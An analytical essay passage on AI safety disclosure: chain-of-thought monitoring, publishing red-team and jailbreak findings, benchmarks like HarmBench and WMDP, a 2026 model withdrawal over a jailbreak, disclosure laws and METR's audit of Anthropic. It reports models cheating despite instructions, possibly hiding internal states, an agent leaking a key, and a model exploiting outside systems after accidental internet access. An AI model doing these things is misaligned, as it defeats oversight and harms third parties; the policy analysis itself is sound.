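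Keeping the reasoning that users see polite is an easier problem, because a developer can leave the chain of thought untrained and show users a summary written by a separate model. The summary can be suitable for children while the monitor reads the original. However, users and outside researchers can't check the summary against the full reasoning. The approach also fails for open-weight models, because anyone who runs one can read its raw reasoning. Their developers therefore have a stronger incentive to train that reasoning to be presentable.

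Leaving the reasoning untrained doesn't guarantee that it stays truthful either. Redwood Research notes that training on a model's answers can also change its reasoning, and that companies partly train new models on the output of older ones, whose reasoning may already be less reliable. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK's AI Security Institute, compared two training runs in which a model learned to cheat although its instructions forbade it. The model's reasoning matched its cheating in the run without regularisation but not in the run with it. Two runs are weak evidence, but they suggest that the regularisation that kept models honest in Cundy and Gleave's experiment could make reasoning less informative in other settings.

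The same choice arises over a model's tone. In April 2026, Anthropic warned that training a model to suppress emotional expression might teach it to hide its internal states without removing them. It did not present this as something a model had already learned to do. A customer-service model that never sounds distressed is more pleasant to deal with, and most companies would readily choose it. But if the distress was a sign that the model was about to cheat on a task it couldn't solve, the company would have removed a useful warning.

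## Publishing red-team findings: better defences and ready-made attacks

Red-teaming lowers both near-term harm and the risk of catastrophe, but publishing the results can create a conflict between efforts to reduce the two. Publication lets other developers repair the same fault, customers avoid a bad product, and outsiders check a company's claims about its safeguards. Attackers can also read the results and copy the attacks that worked.

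The risk of publishing a red-team finding depends on what the testers found. Publishing a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards, adds little risk if it only makes a chatbot insult women, since most people could write such insults unaided. A jailbreak that unlocks a leading model's hacking skills may help someone attack a power grid. The conflict arises when the same jailbreak does both, because publishing it helps developers stop the insults but also helps attackers use the model for hacking.

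### What a red team can publish

Testers can choose how much to reveal. The table starts with what usually helps attackers least.

| What the team publishes | Who gains | What an attacker saves |
|---|---|---|
| That a flaw exists | Users, who can take care, and regulators, who can ask about it | Doubt about whether the model is worth attacking |
| How often it works | Customers comparing models, and researchers tracking progress | Time spent on better-protected models |
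| The test questions | Anyone who wants to run the same test on another model | Some of the work of deciding what to ask |
| The prompts that succeeded | Developers whose models share the flaw, and people who build filters | The search for a working prompt, which can take experts days or months |
| The harmful answers | People who train filters to recognise such text | The need for a model at all |

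Publishing a harmful answer is usually more dangerous than publishing the prompt that produced it, because the information in the answer remains useful after developers block the prompt. But a list of questions written by weapons experts could show an amateur which problems matter, and some answers, such as a rude limerick, endanger nobody.

Withholding details also has a downside. If a company announces that a jailbreak works 2% of the time but doesn't publish the prompt, nobody outside the company can repeat the test.

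### Four public collections

In 2022, Anthropic released 38,961 conversations, including both prompts and answers, in which 324 paid online workers tried to make its models misbehave (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, 2022). At each turn, the workers picked the more harmful of two answers. Anthropic used these choices to train a program that scores how harmful an answer is, then trained models to score well. Those models became harder to attack as they grew larger, while plain models did not.

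Most of the attacks concerned near-term harm. In a labelled sample, the most common themes were discrimination, hate speech, violence, dishonesty and bullying. The argument for releasing the data was that smaller groups could not afford to collect it themselves, since the workers' pay alone was at least $60,000. But somebody could also use the conversations to train a deliberately harmful model or find weaknesses in systems already in use. Anthropic withheld the scoring program, which could reward harmful answers as easily as harmless ones. It also removed every conversation that a filter flagged for possible personal details, such as addresses.

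Ganguli and colleagues thought the benefits outweighed the risks, but they regretted deciding "in a vacuum", without a neutral forum to consult. They also acknowledged that their workers might lack the expertise to judge answers about bombs or drugs. That mattered little with the weak models of 2022, but releasing a 2026 model's answers on the same terms would be reckless.

AdvBench, a list of harmful requests from 2023, contains no such answers, and fulfilling many of its requests hardly requires a model. When Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) were preparing *HarmBench*, one of them tried to fulfil 20 randomly chosen AdvBench requests using Google and succeeded with half. By the marginal-risk test, publishing those requests gives an attacker almost nothing, but a model that refuses them also does little to protect people.

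HarmBench was meant to be a harder test. It has 510 harmful tasks, 100 of which come with background text that makes a search engine nearly useless. The researcher tried 20 of those 100 with Google and couldn't complete any. Tasks like these are also more useful to criminals, so Mazeika and colleagues trimmed details that could help them. For tests of whether a model reproduces copyrighted text, they released only hashes, digital fingerprints that let a program recognise a passage but can't be turned back into it.

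Mazeika and colleagues took less care with HarmBench's attack software. HarmBench compares 18 ways of attacking a model, many of them automatic, and a program that writes new jailbreaks saves an attacker far more work than a list of requests does. The same software also makes HarmBench useful for defence. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes HarmBench as valuable because it lets researchers develop attacks and defences together. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small model against one of the strongest automatic attacks. The attack then succeeded 5.9% of the time, compared with about 30% against the most resistant earlier models.

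The training helped less against attacks that looked different. For the same reason, a public test can lose its value once developers train on it, since a good score may then mean only that the model recognises the test. Mazeika and colleagues reserved 410 of the tasks for testing and asked developers not to train on them, but they cannot enforce this. A company could also train on them by accident if it collects training data from the web.

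Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) designed the fourth collection, *The WMDP Benchmark*, to measure whether a model has knowledge that would help somebody build a biological, chemical or cyber weapon. To avoid publishing that knowledge, they wrote 4,157 multiple-choice questions on neighbouring topics, such as the research that comes before a dangerous step. At least two experts checked every question, two more looked for sensitive information in the biology and chemistry questions, and lawyers reviewed the set under US export rules.

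This process removed 122 biology questions, which Li and colleagues kept private and used to check the public ones. They altered two models to remove hazardous knowledge. One model's score on the public biology questions fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while its score on a general knowledge test fell by only 1.5 points. Both models scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, before and after the change. This is good evidence that a team can withhold its most dangerous material and keep most of the defensive benefit, although it comes from two fairly small models. The change also removed knowledge of introductory virology and computer security that students and defenders need.

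Researchers still use the public questions. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) uses them to test a newer method of removing knowledge from one of the same models. The questions still work for this purpose as long as the researchers don't train on them. They are a weaker test of a commercial model now that they are public, because its developer could train it to fail exactly these questions.

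Misuse of such collections would be hard to detect, because the publisher cannot see when someone trains a model on a downloaded copy. The nearest precedent that Ganguli and colleagues discuss is GPT-4chan, a model that an independent researcher trained on abusive posts from an internet forum and released in 2022. The posts were not red-team data, but the researcher could have used red-team data just as easily.

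### How software researchers disclose flaws

Security researchers have argued about publication for decades, and most have settled on coordinated disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw reports it privately to the software's maker, gives the maker time to prepare a fix, and then publishes the details. But once the fix is released, attackers can study it to find the flaw and exploit it against anyone who has not yet installed the fix.

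Attackers can also start before a fix is released. In late November 2021 a researcher at Alibaba privately reported Log4Shell, a flaw in a free component that a vast number of programs use to keep logs. On 9 December, a day before the fix was officially released, somebody published a working attack. Criminals were soon scanning the internet for vulnerable machines, and the first fix was incomplete. Many organisations spent weeks finding out which of their products contained the component.

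Silence would still have been worse, because owners can't repair a flaw they don't know about. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, explain why openness usually does more good than harm in software. Programmers can often write a fix within weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and many programs install it automatically. Attackers may also find the flaw themselves, so secrecy gives limited protection.

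### Whether AI flaws are harder to fix

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote their paper after a dispute about GPT-2, an early language model. In 2019 OpenAI delayed releasing the largest version because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Two master's students soon built their own copy to show that the delay was futile. Other critics borrowed an argument from software security, that attackers would build such models anyway and defenders needed to study them.

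Shevlane and Dafoe objected that this reasoning depends on a fix being available. Criminals had recently used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone and trick an employee into sending money. They exploited the fact that people recognise each other by voice, which nobody can patch. Software that detects fake voices would have to listen to private calls and would sometimes flag real people. Attackers could also train their systems to evade it. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research will reduce security in "a significant fraction of cases", though their analysis leaves out benefits such as scientific progress.

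That argument is strong for research that gives people a new way to deceive or injure others. It applies less well to jailbreaks, because a jailbreak exploits a flaw in a product, which the product's owner may be able to fix. The owner of a closed model can change a filter on its own servers and protect every user at once, which is faster than most software updates. Anthropic trained a new filter for Fable 5 in less than three weeks.

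Such a fix is narrower than a software patch, however. It blocks one technique but leaves others open, and it may also block more innocent requests. Shevlane and Dafoe were right on this point. Anthropic concedes in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that software flaws are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks, and that probably nobody can make a model fully resistant.

Publishing a jailbreak for an open-weight model helps attackers little, because anyone who has the weights can train the safeguards away. This is true even though the developer can't fix copies that people have already downloaded. Publication is most dangerous when one jailbreak works on several companies' closed models. If the finder publishes as soon as the first company has a fix, the other companies' models are still exposed.

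Shevlane and Dafoe reject the common defence that somebody else would publish soon, and ask instead "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Their question is better, and it avoids a flaw that the defence shares with measuring marginal risk against a baseline that moves with every release.

### The bird flu papers

Biologists faced a similar decision in 2011 about a hazard with no quick fix. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin, made forms of the H5N1 bird flu virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. In December, a US biosecurity advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to publish the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat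 the work.

Many flu researchers wanted full publication. Health officials who monitor the virus in birds could use the results to recognise dangerous mutations, and vaccine makers could prepare for them. One compromise was to give the details only to vetted scientists, but no system existed for doing so, and nobody could agree on one in time. In March 2012 the board changed its mind after seeing revised papers. It approved Kawaoka's unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6, partly because the revision made clear that the ferrets infected through the air had not died. The Dutch government also made Fouchier obtain an export licence before he could send his paper to *Science*. Both papers were published in full by the end of June.

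Nobody has traced an outbreak to the published research, but that is weak reassurance, since a single successful attack could kill millions. It also doesn't show that the board was right. The board could recommend withholding the details, but it had no way to share them with only the right people, so it had to choose between publishing everything and wasting useful research. AI developers and governments would do better to set up a way to share dangerous findings selectively before they need it.

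### The withdrawal of Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government had a leading AI model withdrawn because of a red-team finding that the public could not see. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. The same day Xander Davies, who leads red-teaming at Britain's AI Security Institute, wrote that his team had found a jailbreak for single questions within hours. In two more days they had extended it to work sometimes on longer tasks, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). Davies gave the public a rough idea of how strong the safeguards were without giving attackers the prompt.

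In a second case, Amazon's researchers got Fable to provide restricted information about cyberattacks. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, contacted senior US officials about the finding on 11 June, according to press reports collected in Nolan (2026), *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*. It is unclear whether the government had asked Amazon to test the model, and Amazon would not discuss the details.

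The Commerce Department's ban on access by foreign nationals reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm the next day. It covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, and it led the company to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the ban the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

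The government explained its order in posts and briefings. Nolan reports that David Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had found the jailbreak. Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and had acted reluctantly when Amodei refused. Other officials described the order as a last resort after hours of talks. The news site Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but Semafor could not say what evidence the government had. Anthropic said officials had never raised this suspicion with the company.

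Anthropic's side is better documented because the company published it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the letter gave no specific details of the concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It said the technique had found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases of leading models.

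On 30 June, the day the controls ended, Anthropic gave a fuller account. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. The earlier statement had not mentioned that code. Anthropic said it had tested eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the same demonstration. It had still trained its new filter to block the technique, although this meant the filter would stop harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

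If this account is accurate, the jailbreak added very little to what attackers could already do, and the order was a serious overreaction. Outsiders could not check the account because they did not have Amazon's report, and the fullest description of it came from a company that had just filed to sell shares to the public. The finding may have worried officials because it hinted at a broader weakness or because they had intelligence about who was using the jailbreak, and either reason would make the order easier to defend.

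Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government did not publish the order, the reason for it or the law it relied on. The most likely legal basis was a power to tell a company privately that it needs an export licence, which the Commerce Department has used for chip sales to China. Without the reasons, other developers could not tell what would get their own models withdrawn. An official told Axios that no other model on the market posed the same risk, but the German broadcaster DW later reported that OpenAI had received a request to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

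When the US lifted the export controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). He said publicly that the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, as Bove (2026) reported. He did not say in either statement how dangerous the jailbreak had been.

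The British MP Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of hospitals and companies had lost access to the tool overnight, in the middle of vital research. He gave no evidence that patients had suffered, but losing a service that a hospital relies on is a near-term harm. A precaution against catastrophe may justify that harm, but the hospitals had no way of knowing whether this one did.

Officials had good reason to keep the prompt secret while it still worked, but much less reason to withhold an estimate of how much it helped attackers. Anthropic has since drafted a scale for making such estimates, which runs from 0 to 4 and combines four questions: how much more the jailbreak lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily an attacker could find it. With access to Amazon's report, a body outside the US government,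 such as Britain's AI Security Institute, could have published answers to these questions without revealing any of the prompt. The answer to the first would have been directly relevant to the dispute between Anthropic and the government.

On this scale, a jailbreak gets the top score for ease of discovery once it is public, and zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. These scores correctly reflect the immediate danger, but they can make a flaw look less urgent when its reporter stays quiet, which gives a reporter who feels ignored a reason to publish.

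### Better ways to report flaws

Many people who find a flaw have nowhere to report it. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined the policies of 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% had no channel for reporting flaws. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 of the best-known reporting systems, run by developers, security agencies and databases of AI incidents. Only three accepted anonymous reports. One form had seven fields and another had 53. Someone whose jailbreak works on several companies' models usually has to report it to each company separately, and some people post it on social media instead.

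Longpre and colleagues built a shared form for reporting flaws after consulting 49 experts, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The reporter fills it in once and can send it to several developers, security agencies and databases. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes a related system in which coordination centres route reports to subscribers, so that Meta, for example, would receive every report about its Llama 3.3 model. Either would help with jailbreaks that affect many companies. But more people would see each unfixed flaw, and a centre that stores the reports would be an attractive target for thieves. The shared form reduces this risk by letting reporters download a report and deliver it themselves.

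Waiting before publication gives developers time to act on such reports. The delay should depend on the fix, and a few weeks may be enough for a jailbreak on a closed model. Security researchers commonly set a deadline so that a company can't stall forever, and AI researchers could do the same. A deadline makes no sense for knowledge that would help somebody make a pathogen, because no fix is coming. It is better to keep that material private permanently, as Li and colleagues did with their 122 questions, provided that qualified researchers can apply to use it.

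Outside testers also take personal risks. A company's terms of service may forbid the tests that would expose a flaw, and the company can close a tester's account or sue. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) asks developers to promise not to take legal action against researchers who test in good faith and follow established disclosure practices, and not to close their accounts for it. It adds that the company must not be the only judge of good faith, as it could be under Meta's and Anthropic's policies at the time. This condition matters most, because a company could otherwise withdraw the protection from anyone who embarrassed it. The disclosure rules also make it harder for attackers to claim good faith, because testers have to report flaws that an attacker would want to keep secret.

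A company's promise doesn't bind prosecutors. In many countries, possessing sexual images of children is a crime whatever the reason, so a tester who saves one as proof that a model can produce them may break the law. Of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues compared, only one gave guidance on such material. Their own form includes guidance, but only legislators can make the testing itself lawful.

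## Disclosure laws and information that must stay secret

Several legislatures have recently passed laws on how much AI companies must tell the public about their models. Disclosure helps people whom AI has already harmed, but some of the facts they want could also help an attacker get past a safeguard or help a rival company build a more powerful model sooner.

### Who needs the facts, and who else could use them

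Suppose somebody uses a commercial image model to make sexual pictures of a real woman, although the model has a filter against this. If she sues the developer, she may need to show that it knew how often the filter failed. A court can order the developer to hand over the test results that would prove this, but her lawyers have to know enough to ask for them. Similarly, journalists depend on published documents because they can't check whether a company kept its safety promises unless those promises are public.

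The woman's lawyers and an attacker usually want different facts. The lawyers want the filter's failure rate, while an attacker wants to know how it decides what to block. Similarly, a hospital that sends patient records to an AI company needs to know that someone competent has tested the company's security, while a thief wants to know which computers store which data. Results on dangerous capabilities are harder to separate this way because the same fact can be useful to both groups. If tests show that a model can break into industrial control systems, power companies should hear about it quickly, but criminals would learn from the same result which model to try, and foreign spies would learn which one to steal.

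Few people harmed by today's AI need to know a company's research methods, but even a short description of a training technique might save a rival months of failed experiments. That could increase the risk of catastrophe if faster progress leaves less time to make powerful systems safe. Secrecy also protects the company's profits, so when a developer cites safety as its reason for withholding information, outsiders find it hard to judge whether that is the real motive.

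Publishing results while keeping mechanisms secret removes most of the conflict, but not all of it. For example, a filter might treat a dialect as a sign of bad intent and keep refusing people who write in it. Refusal rates would show the disparity, but to prove its cause, the people refused might have to show how the filter makes decisions. Explaining that publicly would also teach attackers how to word their requests.

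### What the laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train the largest models and puts extra duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the framework must cover how a company secures unreleased model weights, information that would also interest attackers. Before releasing a new model, developers must publish a report summarising the catastrophic risks they assessed, the results and the role of any outside evaluators, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

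Other documents go only to the state. Developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable agency within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury (Wilson Sonsini, 2025). Large developers also send the office their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The public can't request the incident reports, because the law exempts them from California's Public Records Act (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). Officials may share the reports with the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security.

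California's SB 53 (2025) lets a developer redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, according to the law firm ZwillGen. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the need for secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years. The law doesn't require anyone to routinely compare the redacted and full versions. The attorney general can sue a developer that breaks the rules, but would first need some reason to suspect that a redaction was improper.

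"Trade secrets" is the broadest of these grounds, because almost anything a company has learned about training models is valuable partly because competitors don't know it. A test result is not a trade secret merely because it would embarrass the company, but the developer is the first to decide whether a result qualifies, and its decision is usually final.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and resembles California's law in most respects, including the public framework and the grounds for redaction. Its deadline for reporting incidents is much shorter, at 72 hours, and fines reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A faster report helps officials respond, but it gives an injured person no more information than California's slower one.

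Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Auditors will presumably have to read what the public sees only in redacted form. Illinois is therefore the state most likely to catch a bad redaction, if auditors report on what a company removed as well as whether it followed its own framework.

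The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI relies more on the regulator. A company that signs gives the EU's AI Office its full safety framework, and a full report on each of its riskiest models by the time the model goes on sale. It may redact the model report only where national security law requires it. The company publishes summaries only where they are needed to assess or reduce large-scale risks, and may remove details that would weaken a safeguard or reveal sensitive commercial information. The AI Office can compare the published summaries with the full documents, but the code doesn't oblige it to tell anyone what it finds.

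All four sets of rules aim mainly at catastrophe. Someone denied a loan by an algorithm will learn almost nothing from a framework about bioweapons and loss of control. Of the documents these rules call for, the most useful for near-term harm are probably the incident reports, which go to officials under the American laws and which California keeps from the public.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

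The best-documented dispute over redactions concerns research methods. METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests advanced models, spent more than eleven weeks in 2026 investigating how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Such a speedup could raise the risk of catastrophe, because models that help build their successors could improve faster than people can check them. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) recounts that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal test scores, computing use and staff numbers. METR took no money, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

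METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. It told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could share its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

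Those terms were better than the ones METR had worked under a few weeks earlier. The table compares them with the terms for two other pieces of work on Anthropic: METR's September summary of its tests of Mythos 5.1, and Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

| Date in 2026 | What METR examined | Anthropic's power over the text | What happened |
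|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September | A model before release | Could review and edit it | METR approved the final text |
| 20 October | Part of Anthropic's August risk report | Could redact it or veto publication | No redactions, minor changes of wording |
| 5 November | AI's effect on Anthropic's research | Could redact non-public information | Most of the key evidence removed |

Heavy redaction can result from good access, so counting redactions alone can mislead readers about which report to trust. The November report had the most redactions because METR had seen data that Anthropic had never shown an outsider. In October, METR had seen only Anthropic's own report, so there was less to redact.

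Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report on 27 November. Pip White, who heads Anthropic's British and Irish business, refused on 4 December. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) wrote that the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers, but conceded that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day under the same title, asking for a copy in confidence and giving Anthropic until 11 December.

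Byrne's second request is harder to refuse. The danger of speeding up other developers justifies keeping the report from the public, but it doesn't by itself justify keeping it from a committee that promises secrecy, because rivals can't use a document they never see. Anthropic could reasonably object that politicians and their staff leak, but it should address that by offering a secure reading room rather than refusing.

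The reason is also weak because Anthropic would lose money by helping its rivals, so it has a commercial motive for the same redactions even if it sincerely believes that helping them would be dangerous. White's letter gives both reasons in one sentence. Someone with access to the redacted passages could apply the marginal-risk test by asking what a competitor's researchers would learn from each one. METR has that access but could not overrule a redaction.

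The redactions mainly hinder governments trying to judge how close a dangerous system is, so secrecy meant to reduce the risk of catastrophe may also increase it. Few people harmed by today's AI need Anthropic's training data to get redress, so this too is only partly a conflict between reducing present harms and preventing catastrophe.

### What readers can still check

The main public evidence is an index that combines a model's results on many tests into one score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR suggested that the ratio for all developers may be lower because METR had underestimated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic tunes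 its models to tests less than other companies do.

Readers can therefore see how much the answer depends on METR's choices, and compare Anthropic's public models with everyone else's. They can't rerun the tests on models that Anthropic never released, and those models changed the result. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, observes that somebody looking only at public models could see a single jump in April 2026 and otherwise steady progress. Adding the latest internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9, according to his *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

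METR's other conclusions are much harder to check. It guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the speed-up, and it saw no obstacle that would stop progress from accelerating further. METR's reputation is good evidence for the second conclusion, but the public can't check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible obstacles.

Anthropic says it broadly agrees with the findings. This is weaker support than it would be if the findings hurt the company, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and investors may like to hear that its models are improving twice as fast. Its amended share filing of 10 November is more useful. In it, Anthropic acknowledged meeting the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in its own safety policy, but attributed this to its expectations of future models rather than to observations of current ones.

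### What outside access adds to an audit

METR's most important findings came from internal records, which supports Casper and colleagues' case for giving auditors deeper access. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

Internal documents also allowed METR to compare Anthropic's private and public statements. In its published risk report of August 2026, Anthropic stated that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less certain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

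The public statement matched Anthropic's best guess, so it wasn't false, but it left out a doubt that readers needed. That doubt contained no training technique for a rival to copy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Only someone with the private version could have compared it with the public statement.

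### Auditors as a security risk

Each outsider who receives a secret might leak it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in a given year the developer has a 5% chance of leaking a sensitive document, an auditor 3% and a regulator 2%. If all three hold a copy and their chances are independent, the chance of a leak is 1 - (0.95 × 0.97 × 0.98), or about 9.7%, compared with 5% if only the developer holds one. Outside review would nearly double the risk in this example, although the developer would still be the most likely single source of a leak. If the auditor and the regulator read the document on the developer's premises and took no copy away, most of the increase would disappear.

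METR staff who work on an unreleased model refer to it by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", and only they can see its answers. METR's February 2026 account of its confidentiality rules also warns staff about rooms with thin walls and revealing titles in shared calendars.

In March 2026, an attacker found a badly protected program that a METR researcher had put online, got an AI agent running there to reveal a digital key, and spent three weeks using about $600,000 worth of free access to public models. The damage was limited partly because the researcher had no access to anything sensitive. In May, while other attackers were probing METR's systems, METR accidentally exposed a database that was meant to hold only data on public models but also contained some sensitive output from private ones. An independent researcher found and reported the exposure. METR's security update of August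 2026 concludes that the attackers almost certainly never saw the private data.

The March case suggests that dividing up access works, but the May case shows that one batch of misfiled data can undo a careful system of permissions. A larger network of auditors would include organisations with less money and experience than METR, so a law that requires audits should also set security standards for auditors.

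Auditors who run dangerous models create a different risk. According to a news report quoted by Willison (2026), Meta said that Irregular, an outside company that tests its models, accidentally gave one of them internet access, and that the model then exploited a flaw in another company's systems. OpenAI had a similar accident in July with no outside tester involved. Auditors who rely on records and interviews avoid this risk.

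Two cases that became public in October 2026 illustrate that developers also have trouble keeping secrets. On 9 October, police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room that executives used. TechSpot reported in *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026) that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its model weights. The engineer has pleaded not guilty, and no court has ruled on the allegation, which concerns an employee rather than an auditor.

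In the other case, researchers at the security start-up Cathedral said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in less than 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion, which it said had exposed some customers' contact and account details but no weights, source code or conversations with its models. It also said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules for reporting flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026).

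The two cases show at most that staff and suppliers already give outsiders possible ways into an AI company, so a well-guarded auditor would add less risk there than at a company with no leaks. Neither case shows that auditors leak, and neither involved the theft of a model. The Anthropic case also shows why some disclosure can't wait. Customers whose details had leaked needed to know so they could watch for fraud, but they didn't need to know exactly how the agents had got in.

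### Layered disclosure, and the suspicion of a cover-up

One remedy is to give different readers different versions of the report. The public would get a summary with conclusions, error rates and a list of what the developer removed, while a regulator would get the full report. Somebody independent of the developer would read both and state publicly whether the summary is fair. The EU code includes the first two parts, and Illinois may have something like the third. None of the four sets of rules clearly requires all three.

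Critics of corporate secrecy suspect that companies will cite danger to hide ordinary failings, such as careless testing or a broken promise. METR's reviews of Anthropic give some support to both sides. The changed wording in August is the kind of omission critics expect. In May 2026, METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion on automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with too few people and badly framed questions, a flaw in method that the need to protect secret techniques would not have excused.

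But outsiders have often found redactions harmless. Lucas Sato of METR listed what the group had removed from its published evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, mainly longer extracts of the model's reasoning and details of a checklist, and wrote that none of it had affected the conclusions. Checking redactions is also practical, because METR has compared full and redacted versions of Anthropic's documents since at least METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

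These cases suggest that laws that regulate only redactions miss information that developers leave out of their reports entirely. Anthropic's February report contained no redactions that the company asked METR to comment on. But it relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic never published, and METR didn't review whether leaving this out was appropriate, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. A developer can hide a bad result without having to justify a redaction if its report never mentions the result. An independent checker therefore has to look for omissions in the underlying records, as well as compare the redacted and unredacted reports.

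The checker must also be able to displease the company without losing access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that METR's work depends on good relations with developers, and that this influenced the design of the exercise, including an option for companies to leave silently. METR also made a subjective judgement about which removed details mattered enough to mention. It was unusually candid about this, but an auditor that the company can decline to invite back always has some reason to be gentle. A regulator could appoint the checker instead, or Congress could demand the documents itself. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

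Outside review can also be slow. METR's review of the August report appeared on 5 November, almost four months after the date of the models it covered. If Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as before, they now change about as much in four months as they used to in eight. A checker working inside the company before publication, as METR did in the autumn, could shorten the delay by approving the public summary on the day it appears.

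Layered disclosure is least useful to people harmed by AI. A regulator who reads the full incident report can punish the company, but an injured person can't use the report to sue. Courts can already address this by letting both sides' lawyers and experts read a sensitive document without publishing it. This would resolve most of the conflict over the filter that discriminates by dialect, because an expert could explain to the court how the filter works without revealing it to attackers.

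Legislators could also put a time limit on secrecy. A filter's design stops being useful to attackers once the developer replaces it, and a training method loses its commercial value when rivals catch up. California makes developers keep the unredacted text for five years but doesn't make them publish it afterwards. A law could require them to publish each redacted passage after a year or two unless they convinced a regulator that it was still dangerous. This would reduce security only slightly, and it would discourage companies from hiding failings they would later have to explain. Information that could help someone make a weapon would need a permanent exception.

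## Monitoring users to prevent misuse, and the cost to privacy

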